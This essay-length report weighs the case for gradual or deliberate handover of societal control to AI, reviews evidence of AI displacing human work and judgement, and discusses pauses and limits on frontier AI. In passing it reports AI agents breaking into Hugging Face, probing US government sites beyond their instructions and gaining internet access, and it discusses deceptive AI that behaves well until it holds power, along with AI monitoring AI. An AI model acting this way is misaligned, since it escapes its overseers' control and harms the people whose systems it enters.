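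In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes a man with the same attitude who builds AI at one of the big companies. He didn't want AI to rule over people, but he believed that nobody could now stop superintelligence and saw no alternative to AI rule once it arrived. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks and doesn't name him. Her account and Ball's are good evidence that the view exists, but neither shows how common it is.

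Ball rejects the consensus. He argues that if its supporters had been told five or ten years ago what AI can do today, they would probably have predicted much more unemployment and much less human control than there is now.

He is probably right that enthusiasts underestimate how long AI takes to replace people in work it can already do. But he is guessing at what people might have predicted, and Todd found that most forecasters correctly expected AI not to have large effects on employment yet. Wages may also rise before they collapse, so a healthy labour market in 2026 is only weak evidence against gradual disempowerment.

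Ball also says he could be proved wrong if autonomous AI companies start to beat companies run by people. In that case, he told the audience, society may have to give up many of the basic principles of liberalism. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that opposing AI control is enough, because every alternative he has seen looks worse or unstable unless nobody builds superintelligence.

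### Slow adoption and human bottlenecks

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that advances in AI take time to affect work because a new method has to become a useful product, and organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and trained their workers differently. In 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

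They also expect people to stay responsible for results. As AI takes over more tasks, more jobs will consist of specifying what it should do and checking that it does so. On this view, caution can help a company compete. The robotaxi company Cruise lost its permit to operate in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Its owner later stopped funding the service, while Waymo, a more careful rival, kept growing.

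An accident hurts a company only if outsiders can see it and the company bears the consequences. A robotaxi crash meets both conditions. A wrong benefits decision may meet neither, because the claimant bears the consequences and may never learn the reason for the decision. Slow adoption delays displacement but doesn't determine how far it eventually goes. Electric motors were adopted slowly and still replaced steam engines.

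Human bottlenecks limit the effect of even very fast AI. If AI makes a share p of a process instant, the whole process can run at most

1 ÷ (1 − p)

times faster. With p at 90%, that is ten times. Suppose a planning permit takes 100 days, of which staff spend 90 on paperwork and an official spends ten on a decision. AI that finishes the paperwork instantly cuts the total to ten days, and no further improvement in its paperwork can reduce that.

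The official has become more valuable, but removing the official's step would also bring a larger benefit. Before AI, halving the time for the decision would have saved five days out of 100, whereas now it would make the whole process twice as fast. A bottleneck therefore protects people only while AI can't do the remaining step well or the law reserves it for a person. Legislators can keep a ten-day wait so that neighbours have time to object, but they will face growing pressure to shorten it.

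### Law, ownership and votes

AI systems can't vote, hold office or own property, so people own them and are legally in charge. This is a serious objection to the claim that more capable AI would displace people inside institutions. If people use their legal powers, AI could do most of the work without making the important decisions. Shareholders can dismiss a board, and voters can elect a government that taxes AI companies or breaks them up.

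Ownership offers most people little protection, though. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households own. Even shareholders may have little say, as at Anthropic, where the founders' special share outvotes them on most matters. A small group that ruled through AI could be terrible for everyone else, but people would still be deciding what happens. AI would outweigh institutions if the managers were AI and the owners approved whatever they proposed, as many shareholders do today with human managers.

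Votes protect more people because everybody has one, whatever their work is worth. But they protect people only if officials obey the result. Governments that ignored elections have had to fear strikes, protests and soldiers who might refuse orders, and AI could weaken all three threats. Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for rights that exist only on paper. Citizens would therefore do better to secure legal protections while the state still needs their work.

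### Could AI make institutions stronger?

AI that does what people want could also give them more control. It could explain a tax bill to a voter, help a small party draft amendments, find suspicious contracts in a ministry's accounts or clear a court's backlog. Legislatures often struggle to oversee governments because they have far fewer staff, and AI could narrow that gap.

Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, adds that most people already live in a world that others understand better than they do. He thinks the institutions and markets that AI enters matter more than how intelligent it becomes. A patient can rely on a doctor who knows more medicine without losing control of her life, but doctors face competition, answer to professional bodies, can be sued, and need patients. AI advisers would need similar checks, and the people checking them would have to understand the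 advice or be able to test it independently.

Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) describes an essay by the law professor Thomas A. Smith about machines whose advice is reliably better than a person's own judgement. Following such advice is often rational, but an official who does so for an entire career may lose the ability to judge when it is wrong. An institution speeds up this loss if it demands a justification only from people who depart from the recommendation. Telling officials to be braver won't help, because each decision to defer was sensible.

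Smith's argument includes no measurements, but it explains why accurate AI can threaten human control as much as faulty AI does. An institution could respond by having officials decide a sample of cases before they see the AI's recommendation. This would take some time and might reduce accuracy somewhat, but the officials would keep their skills and the institution would learn how often they disagree with the AI.

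### Do institutions serve people now?

The first premise of *Gradual Disempowerment* is that institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, by which it doesn't mean that they are just or satisfy everyone. Even so, researchers dispute how responsive governments are. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 policy questions and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on policy after accounting for those of rich people and organised interests. But *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of these questions, and that the rich got their way only slightly more often when the two groups disagreed.

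A state that needs its citizens may try to control them instead of serving them. Kulveit and colleagues present mass schooling as a response to that need, but in *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), which they cite, Agustina Paglayan finds that rulers often expanded primary schools after civil wars to teach obedience.

If institutions already respond poorly to ordinary people, those people have less influence to lose to AI, but they are also less able to resist losing it. Weak skills have the same two effects. In the United States, the share of adults at or below the lowest level of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. People who struggle with a long text will find it difficult to challenge an AI system's explanation of a tax decision. These weaknesses have causes other than AI, so they aren't evidence that AI has already displaced people, but they do make the later steps of the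 argument more plausible.

### Whose work do institutions depend on?

The three tests for "outweigh" are whose work an institution depends on, whose decisions stand without human review, and whether people can reverse the arrangement. Employment figures are relevant to the first. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the American economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000. Yet unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier.

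Neither number is strong evidence about AI. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, points out that the labour force had shrunk by a million people in a year. If they had all stayed in it and failed to find work, unemployment would have been about 4.6%. But an ageing population and lower immigration explain at least part of the fall. With so few new workers, the economy may need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Welcome to the new zero’*. Small monthly job losses can therefore be mistaken for the effects of automation when they result mostly from demographic change.

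Research on particular groups is more useful. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the most exposed occupations had kept their jobs. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that AI had practically no effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. The studies are compatible if employers first cut back on hiring beginners, though rising interest rates and earlier overhiring in technology may explain part of the American result.

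The leading AI companies have gone furthest in using AI for their own work, since they have the best models and know how to use them. Yet even at Google DeepMind, most code changes still need a person. The company depends on both its staff and its AI, since most changes would stop if the staff stayed home for a month, and work would be much slower if the AI went offline. The situation would be different if most changes, including the most important ones, no longer needed a person.

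### Whose decisions stand?

An MIT study of more than 20 companies found that employees were moving into supervisory roles, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). This fits what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but we can't tell from the employees' roles whether their supervision changes anything.

People are delegating more to chatbots as well. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that the share of conversations in which users handed Claude a complete task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Most of these tasks, such as fixing a program or drafting a letter, are harmless to delegate.

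*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, looked for a more worrying kind of deference in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It searched for cases in which the AI might distort a user's beliefs or make value judgements and personal decisions for them. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though the rate was higher in conversations about relationships and had risen over time. Users rated conversations with this potential more highly than others, so a company that trains its models on user approval could make the problem worse. For a large chatbot, even one in 1,000 conversations involves many people. But the study could not follow what users did afterwards, and giving private advice is quite different from controlling an institution.

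There are clearer cases in government. In September 2025 Albania announced an AI "minister" called Diella to handle public contracts. The decree made the prime minister responsible for Diella, so the title is little evidence of who decides. A less publicised American case is more informative. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a programmer for the government's cost-cutting team had used AI to look for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, grossly overstated the value of many, and marked more than 2,000 for possible cancellation. The department said its staff reviewed such decisions. Whether AI had any real authority there depends on how much time the staff had and how many recommendations they rejected.

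AI agents can also act without anyone's approval. The Harvard Crimson reported that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a serious failure of control, but it isn't evidence that AI runs an institution, because nobody had given the agents authority over Hugging Face.

### Can people take the work back?

The best evidence that people can lose the skills they would need to work without AI comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they started using it. Other changes, such as heavier workloads, could have contributed. But the drop appeared within months and among experienced doctors, so an institution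 can't assume that its staff can resume a task just because they once did it well.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows that people can take back decisions they wrongly handed to a machine, but that doing so can take years. From 2016 the government used an automated calculation to demand repayments from people on benefits. The calculation assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight of the year, which was often false, and the government left them to prove it wrong. The scheme unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Claimants went to court, and the government abandoned the method in 2019 and later cancelled the debts. The calculation was far simpler than modern AI, so an institution can hand over decisions to a machine that is much less capable than its staff. It was also easy to explain to a judge. A court might need much longer to find the fault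 in a large AI model, especially if officials relied on the same model to explain its decisions.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows substantial dependence on AI for some kinds of work, weak human review in some places and early signs of lost skill. It does not yet show a major public institution that meets all three tests. It also can't rule out a rapid change, because few organisations have had time to reorganise around the latest models.

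### Which signs to watch

Several common signs of the shift are easy to misread. The table pairs them with signs that would be more convincing.

| Sign that can mislead | Why | More convincing sign |
|---|---|---|
| A month of job losses | Ageing, migration or a recession can cause them | Labour's share of output falls for years while output grows, most of all in work AI can do |
| AI writes most of the code | People may still choose and check the changes | Most important changes take effect with no person involved |
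| An AI receives an official title | A person may hold the actual power | Officials must justify overruling AI but not following it |
| AI produces most new text | Few people may read it | People get most of their news and advice from AI |
| A company announces an AI chief executive | It may be publicity | AI-run companies take customers from those run by people |
| A law requires an off switch | Nobody may be able to do the work without AI | The institution can't complete a planned week without AI |

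Some reassuring signs are just as unreliable. Employment can stay high in the early stages of displacement, and even if a person signs every decision, they may not have considered it.

Statistical offices already publish labour's share of output, which has been so stable in the United States that a lasting fall of several percentage points would be notable. Researchers would need to rule out other causes, such as the growing market power of large companies, before attributing such a fall to AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose also measuring AI's share of output separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Governments could begin with their own departments, where they can require records of every AI recommendation, every reversal and the time an official spent on each.

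## Weighing the case for handing control to AI on purpose

People could also lose the decisive say through a handover, in which they deliberately give AI lasting authority over society's direction. Gradual disempowerment needs no such decision. Supporters of a handover claim that it would be good and that nothing better will be possible once superintelligence exists. A reader can accept either claim without the other, because the first depends on what people value and the second on which arrangements would last.

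### From self-driving cars to government

Supporters of handing control to AI often begin with self-driving cars, according to *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). They say that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. By the same logic, they argue, if an AI has proved better than people at curing disease and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps morally wrong, to keep control from it.

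This argument slides between three kinds of delegation:

| What people hand over | Example | Who sets the goal | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task | A car drives a passenger to the station | The passenger | The trip is over |
| A class of decisions that people can take back | AI decides all claims for housing benefit | Legislators | Legislators change the law and officials resume the work |
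| Permanent authority over society's direction | AI decides what laws, taxes and armies are for | The AI | Only if the AI agrees |

The reasoning about cars is sound because of conditions that don't hold for permanent authority. People agree on what a crash is. Cars make millions of trips, so regulators can compare them with human drivers before allowing more of them, and can withdraw a permit, as California did with Cruise. The passenger also still chooses the destination. People don't have an agreed measure of whether a society is going in the right direction, and they can't test an AI on a separate society first. Evidence that AI makes fewer mistakes in pursuing a goal does little to show that it should choose the goal.

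Delegating a class of decisions can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. A parliament may keep the legal right to take back decisions about benefits but have no officials left who can make them. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a post on LessWrong, separates handing over trust from handing over decisions and treats both as matters of degree. A government that let AI automate AI research and enter the military, but couldn't rule out that the AI was scheming against people, would have handed over a great deal of trust even if people still made the decisions. One reader of the post adds that a president who makes every decision personally but relies on an AI's briefings may in effect have handed over the decisions.

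### The case for a handover

The best-known defence of deliberately handing control to AI is *Against Against Handover* (October 2026) by the writer Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Alexander treats the state as a service provider. If people value a state only for what it provides, such as safety and fair courts, they have little reason to insist that humans provide those things. Most citizens also have almost no influence over national policy, since a single vote hardly ever decides an election, so they might give up little by accepting a better provider.

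Alexander describes a range of arrangements for handing control to AI, from limited to total. Teslo thinks he favours the fifth, called "God". If people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned, which roughly means that it wants what is good for them, Alexander would let it choose its own direction and humanity's, with a prompt such as "please arrange the world as you see fit".

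The comparison with a service provider supports the limited arrangements much better than it supports total control. Providers and governments have a reason to serve people well because customers can leave and voters can dismiss a government. Nobody could dismiss an AI with total control, so people would lose that leverage.

An essay from the research group Forethought makes a different argument, about moral error. People in the past were confident about practices that now seem terrible, such as slavery, and people today are probably wrong about something too. An AI that enforced present beliefs forever would make those errors permanent. The essay therefore argues for AI that thinks carefully about ethics and acts on its conclusions, even when they conflict with current practice. It notes that someone can agree with this and still think handing control to AI would be bad. People who keep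 the power to change their minds can also correct their errors, as they did with slavery. If an AI reached a conclusion that horrified everyone, people would struggle to tell whether it had discovered a moral truth or malfunctioned.

Supporters could also argue that a permanent handover prevents tyranny, because an AI that obeys nobody can't serve a dictator, while anyone who can recall or redirect a very powerful AI can use it against everyone else. This is a serious argument against giving one person that control, but a weaker one against dividing it among a parliament, courts and several governments, which is how constitutions already deal with dangerous powers.

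### Consent, self-determination and the missing test

Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would agree to one. People alive at the time could consent through a worldwide vote, but the result would also bind everyone born later. Existing constitutions also bind later generations, though those generations can usually amend them. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy, so a majority can't legally take the vote away from later generations.

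Many people also want to run their own lives even if somebody else would do it better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, gives human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. That promise is easy to make until the company has to sacrifice something to keep it, although OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors when it paused some of its work in September.

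Even a well-meaning AI would have to decide whose wishes to follow. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), Jack Despain Zhou argues that there is no single human will for it to serve. Every society and every person has conflicting wishes, so a permanent settlement would create permanent losers, whereas the losers of an election can try again in a few years.

The most practical objection is that nobody knows how to confirm that an AI is benevolent. An AI seeking power would have good reason to behave well until it had it, and people can't identify a benevolent AI with a test that a deceptive one would also pass. Researchers may find better methods, such as reading an AI's goals from its internal workings, but Alexander's condition assumes they already have.

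### An AI that makes fewer mistakes

A hypothetical benefits office shows how valuable the power to recall an AI can be. The office decides 100,000 claims a year. Its officials get 5% of them wrong, while an AI gets 2% wrong. Each year there is a 2% chance that the AI develops a serious fault, perhaps after a change in the law or a hack, and starts getting 30% wrong.

If the office can recall the AI, a fault lasts for one year, after which engineers repair it. To keep their skills, officials go on deciding a tenth of the claims themselves. The expected number of wrong decisions each year is

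0.9 × (0.98 × 2,000 + 0.02 × 30,000) + 0.1 × 5,000 ≈ 2,800.

If the office can't recall the AI, it decides every claim and any fault is permanent. The expected number of wrong decisions in year n is then

2,000 + 28,000 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ).

| Who decides | Year 1 | Year 10 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| AI that the office can recall | 2,800 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| AI that nobody can recall | 2,600 | 7,100 | 14,700 |

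The permanent AI does slightly better at first because it eliminates the mistakes officials made on their tenth of the claims. By the sixth year, its expected errors exceed those of the officials it replaced. Over 30 years, giving up the power to recall the AI is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a serious fault is below about 1 in 1,400. To show this with 95% confidence, an office would have to run for more than 4,000 years without such a fault. Thousands of offices could gather the evidence faster, but not if they all ran the same model and shared its faults.

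People might also recall a good AI in a panic. If they returned control to officials for one year in ten without cause, the expected number of errors would rise only to about 3,000. Recall gives much less protection when a fault does all its damage at once, as it might in an AI that controls weapons, or when the AI can prevent people from recalling it.

The example therefore supports letting accurate AI make many decisions, while also showing that accuracy is a poor reason to make the arrangement permanent.

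### What Anthropic's staff and Amodei said

The disagreement became a public dispute in November 2026. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Earlier that month, Altman had said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026).

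On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios that it was a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some employees agreed that humanity will hand over authority, and in many cases should. The article also quoted Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would lead research and give people orders, and had described a possible economy in which AI distributes resources. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

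Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Newsweek, he distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task from beginning to end (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called the first "a terrible idea" and had a "mixed" view of the second (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

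The writer Connor Williams doubts Amodei's denial. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), he argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Williams adds that the idea is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has considerable influence at Anthropic. Critics also point to an old Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval, and finds that the denial matches Amodei's other public statements.

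Most of the quoted remarks concern tasks or classes of decisions that people could take back. The AI-run economy comes closest to a handover, but Amodei presented it as one possibility. His record therefore fits the denial better than the charge that he wants AI to govern, and his colleagues' views are better evidence about the company than about him. But his distinction doesn't address the many decisions that fall between governing and doing a task. "Life-critical" decisions could include who receives an organ transplant and when the police may use force. He hasn't made clear who would set the goals for these decisions or how people could take them back.

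### How many people want a handover?

Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people in AI safety support handover, with a higher share inside AI companies. Ball told Mills that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone who holds it thinks the outcome is good. Both claims are impressions, and Ball works for one of Anthropic's main competitors. Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, has disowned the "silent consensus" that Ball describes. A useful survey would include separate questions about whether people expect a handover, whether they want one, and whether they mean a permanent one.

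Pollsters rarely ask the public about handing control to AI. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, but people can object to noise and higher electricity bills without having a view on superintelligence. In a more relevant 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever.

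An older survey gave a different impression. In *European Tech Insights 2021*, from IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some seats in national parliaments to an algorithm. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the answers may mostly reflect frustration with politicians. Replacing some members of a parliament is also far from giving AI permanent authority. Williams is probably right that the public would strongly oppose a full handover, but the wording of the question could change the result a lot.

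### Does superintelligence make handover unavoidable?

Many people who dislike the idea of a handover still expect one. In *AI #197* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that strong forces will push towards it once superintelligence exists, and that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." An OpenAI employee who posts as roon describes one such force. In his view, embracing AI has for decades been the best predictor of an organisation's success, and organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to it, whatever their original goals.

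Proponents argue that people should hand control to AI because the alternatives, sharing power with superintelligent AI, controlling it or limiting it, would each collapse or produce something worse. This is persuasive only if there are no other options, and people have only recently begun to look seriously for them.

"Unstable" also needs a closer look. A permanent handover can't be undone, while human control has to survive every decade. If people had a 10% chance of losing control in each decade, the chance that they still had it after a century would be

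0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%,

and after five centuries only about 0.5%. But if the risk began at 10% and halved every decade, as people learned to manage the technology, the chance that they never lost control would be about 81%. To call handover unavoidable, a supporter must show that the risk would stay high, as well as that it exists.

A handover could be unstable too. If several companies and states had superintelligent AI, they would have to agree on which system to obey, and those that disagreed might fight. If each handed control to its own AI, the rivalry that made human control difficult would continue between their AIs.

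The claim that handover is unavoidable is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it would be good. Alexander would hand over control only after people were convinced that the AI was aligned. If competition forces them to hand over control, they can't wait for that, and the AI that takes charge may be whichever one won the competition. A supporter can't dismiss the alternatives by citing competitive pressure and then assume there will be time for careful testing.

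Mowshowitz accepts one alternative to handover, which is not to build superintelligence. So even in his view, handover is unavoidable only once people have built superintelligence, which they could still refuse to do.

### Ways to keep people in charge

The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests using AI to monitor and control other AI. Trusted systems would stay ahead of untrusted ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz objects that this needs a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. People would also depend heavily on the monitors. Using monitors from different developers could reduce that danger, but the monitors might share blind spots if they learned from similar data.

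OpenAI proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin points out, OpenAI doesn't say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if the companies decide for themselves when to loosen the limits, but too harsh if an independent body can stop them.

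*Liberty by design up to speed version* proposes giving legislatures and courts their own AI so that they can oversee a government that uses superintelligence. People would still make the final decisions. The proposal addresses a weakness in relying on new laws, which do little if nobody can enforce them against a much faster executive. But it would work only if legislators could tell when their own AI was wrong, so they would need rival sources of advice and enough time to compare them.

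A limited handoff would give AI more authority but restrict how it could use that authority. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes an AI that would use only cautious methods and pursue minimal goals. It would learn about people's values by interviewing them, without simulating their minds, and postpone projects such as settling space until it understood those values better. One reader replies that institutions could survive formally while their members lost the competence to take back control. Advising an AI and reviewing its proposals would not give people the same practice as doing the work. *AI 2040*, a plan by well-known members of the AI safety community, describes a handover in more detail.

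Another option is a fixed term, after which the AI would lose its authority unless people renewed it. A superintelligent AI might not step down, and it could influence the renewal vote without breaking any rule. The idea is much easier to apply to the systems governments use now. A law could end an AI system's authority after three years unless legislators renewed it, and require the agency using it to work without it for a week before legislators voted.

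## Judging whether the transition could be slowed or stopped

People could avoid a handover by never building superintelligence, or delay it by waiting to build superintelligence until they know more about controlling it. Both options depend on companies and governments keeping to limits that each could gain by breaking.

### What a halt would need

The few companies and states able to train the strongest models would have to agree to stop. They would also need ways to check that nobody was cheating and to keep everyone else from catching up.

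An agreement within one country would not last long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but other countries continued, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A slowdown would preserve a lead for longer than a full stop. If American companies advanced at half speed while a rival six months behind continued at full speed, their lead would last a year. They could also lose that lead immediately if somebody stole their model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

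Compliance with limits on AI is easiest to check where the work needs rare and conspicuous equipment. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the largest data centres draw as much power as a city. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments could therefore enforce limits on compute through the chip supply chain. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also finds workable ways to check some agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons, which states would be reluctant to let a rival's inspectors take apart.

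Better algorithms weaken any limit based on compute. Ho and colleagues found that algorithms improved about threefold a year. If that rate continues, in a little over four years a training run of 10²⁴ calculations would match what a run of 10²⁶, about the size of a recent leading run, can do now. A limit on compute would probably slow the improvement in algorithms too.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model, run it and train it further, and nobody can recall it. A halt therefore can't reduce the world's AI capabilities below those of the best open-weight model already released. Capabilities could still improve during a halt, because people may find ways to get more out of a published model with little extra compute.

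### The race as a game

Suppose two developers each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or wait, and let r be the chance that racing ruins the prize. The table gives one developer's expected reward, in invented units:

| | The rival waits | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | 0 |
| Race | 10(1 − r) | 5(1 − r) |

If the rival waits, a developer can expect 10(1 − r) from racing and 6 from waiting, so mutual waiting is stable once r, the probability of ruin, exceeds 0.4. If the rival races, racing brings 5(1 − r) and waiting brings nothing, so mutual racing is stable unless ruin is certain. Two developers who both know that r is 0.8 could therefore race for an expected reward of 1 each, when they would have had 6 each if both had waited.

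Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects of the other. If a developer thinks the rival will wait with probability q, waiting is the better choice when

6q > (1 − r)(5 + 5q).

| Chance that racing ruins the prize | Confidence needed in the rival's waiting |
|---|---|
| 20% | No confidence is enough |
| 50% | More than 71% |
| 60% | More than 50% |
| 80% | More than 20% |

Inspection can take the place of fear. Suppose each developer would detect a secret race in time to join it with probability d. A cheater would then expect

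(10 − 5d)(1 − r)

instead of 10(1 − r). If r is 0.2, this falls below 6 once d exceeds 50%. Even if racing were perfectly safe, it would fall below 6 once d exceeded 80%. Governments that think the dangers are exaggerated could therefore still keep an agreement, as long as they preferred sharing the prize to fighting over it and expected to catch cheats.

The model leaves out that developers can misjudge r, as in Grace's games, and that there are more than two of them. If each of five rivals independently had a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all five did would be 59%. Real developers can also slow down by degrees, watch one another and change course, which makes cooperation easier than in a single all-or-nothing choice. Finally, waiting earns the reward of 6 only if the prize is still available later.

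The model also leaves out people outside the race, who would bear much of the harm. Counting harm to everyone can change the result. Suppose ruin does 10 units of harm to each developer, whether or not it races, and a second racer raises the chance of ruin from 50% to 70%. Joining the race then has an average payoff of −5.5, compared with −5 for staying out, so mutual racing is no longer stable. A developer who believes that "they will do it anyway" still has to consider how much its own entry would add to the danger.

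### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in August 2026, after its test agents had broken into parts of Hugging Face. Axios described this as a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for the pause, which was early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks.

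A broader pause followed from 20 September to 1 October, covering both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause came after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also reviewing cases in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The company said it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it had fallen short in alignment tests, according to Reuters. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

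Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic also promised that after training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is a short time for society. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they grow by about 30% in that time.

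These pauses show that companies can stop valuable work when they are worried enough, even during a race. But each company chose when to stop and restart, and the pauses lasted weeks. Sam Altman also discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), though agreement may be difficult. OpenAI has since proposed limits and would use prediction error as one test of when a model reaches them (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026), but somebody would still have to check the figures.

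### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he now favours a slowdown he once thought pointless. In 2023, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous AI. Researchers can now study deception and other misbehaviour directly, so he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He worries that within six to twelve months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

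His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic has started on the first step by itself. The second step needs government help because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems.

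*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes careful developers can build it safely.

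Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing the race, so a limit could protect his company's lead. The objection is a good reason to give the decision to a public body, but a weaker argument against slowing down, since a limit that helps Anthropic could also make everyone safer. Embedded evaluators would make secret violations harder, but someone needs the power to act on their reports.

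### Statements, an accord and a bill

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was both strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably. The signatures show that the idea has support beyond a few specialists, but the statement is not binding.

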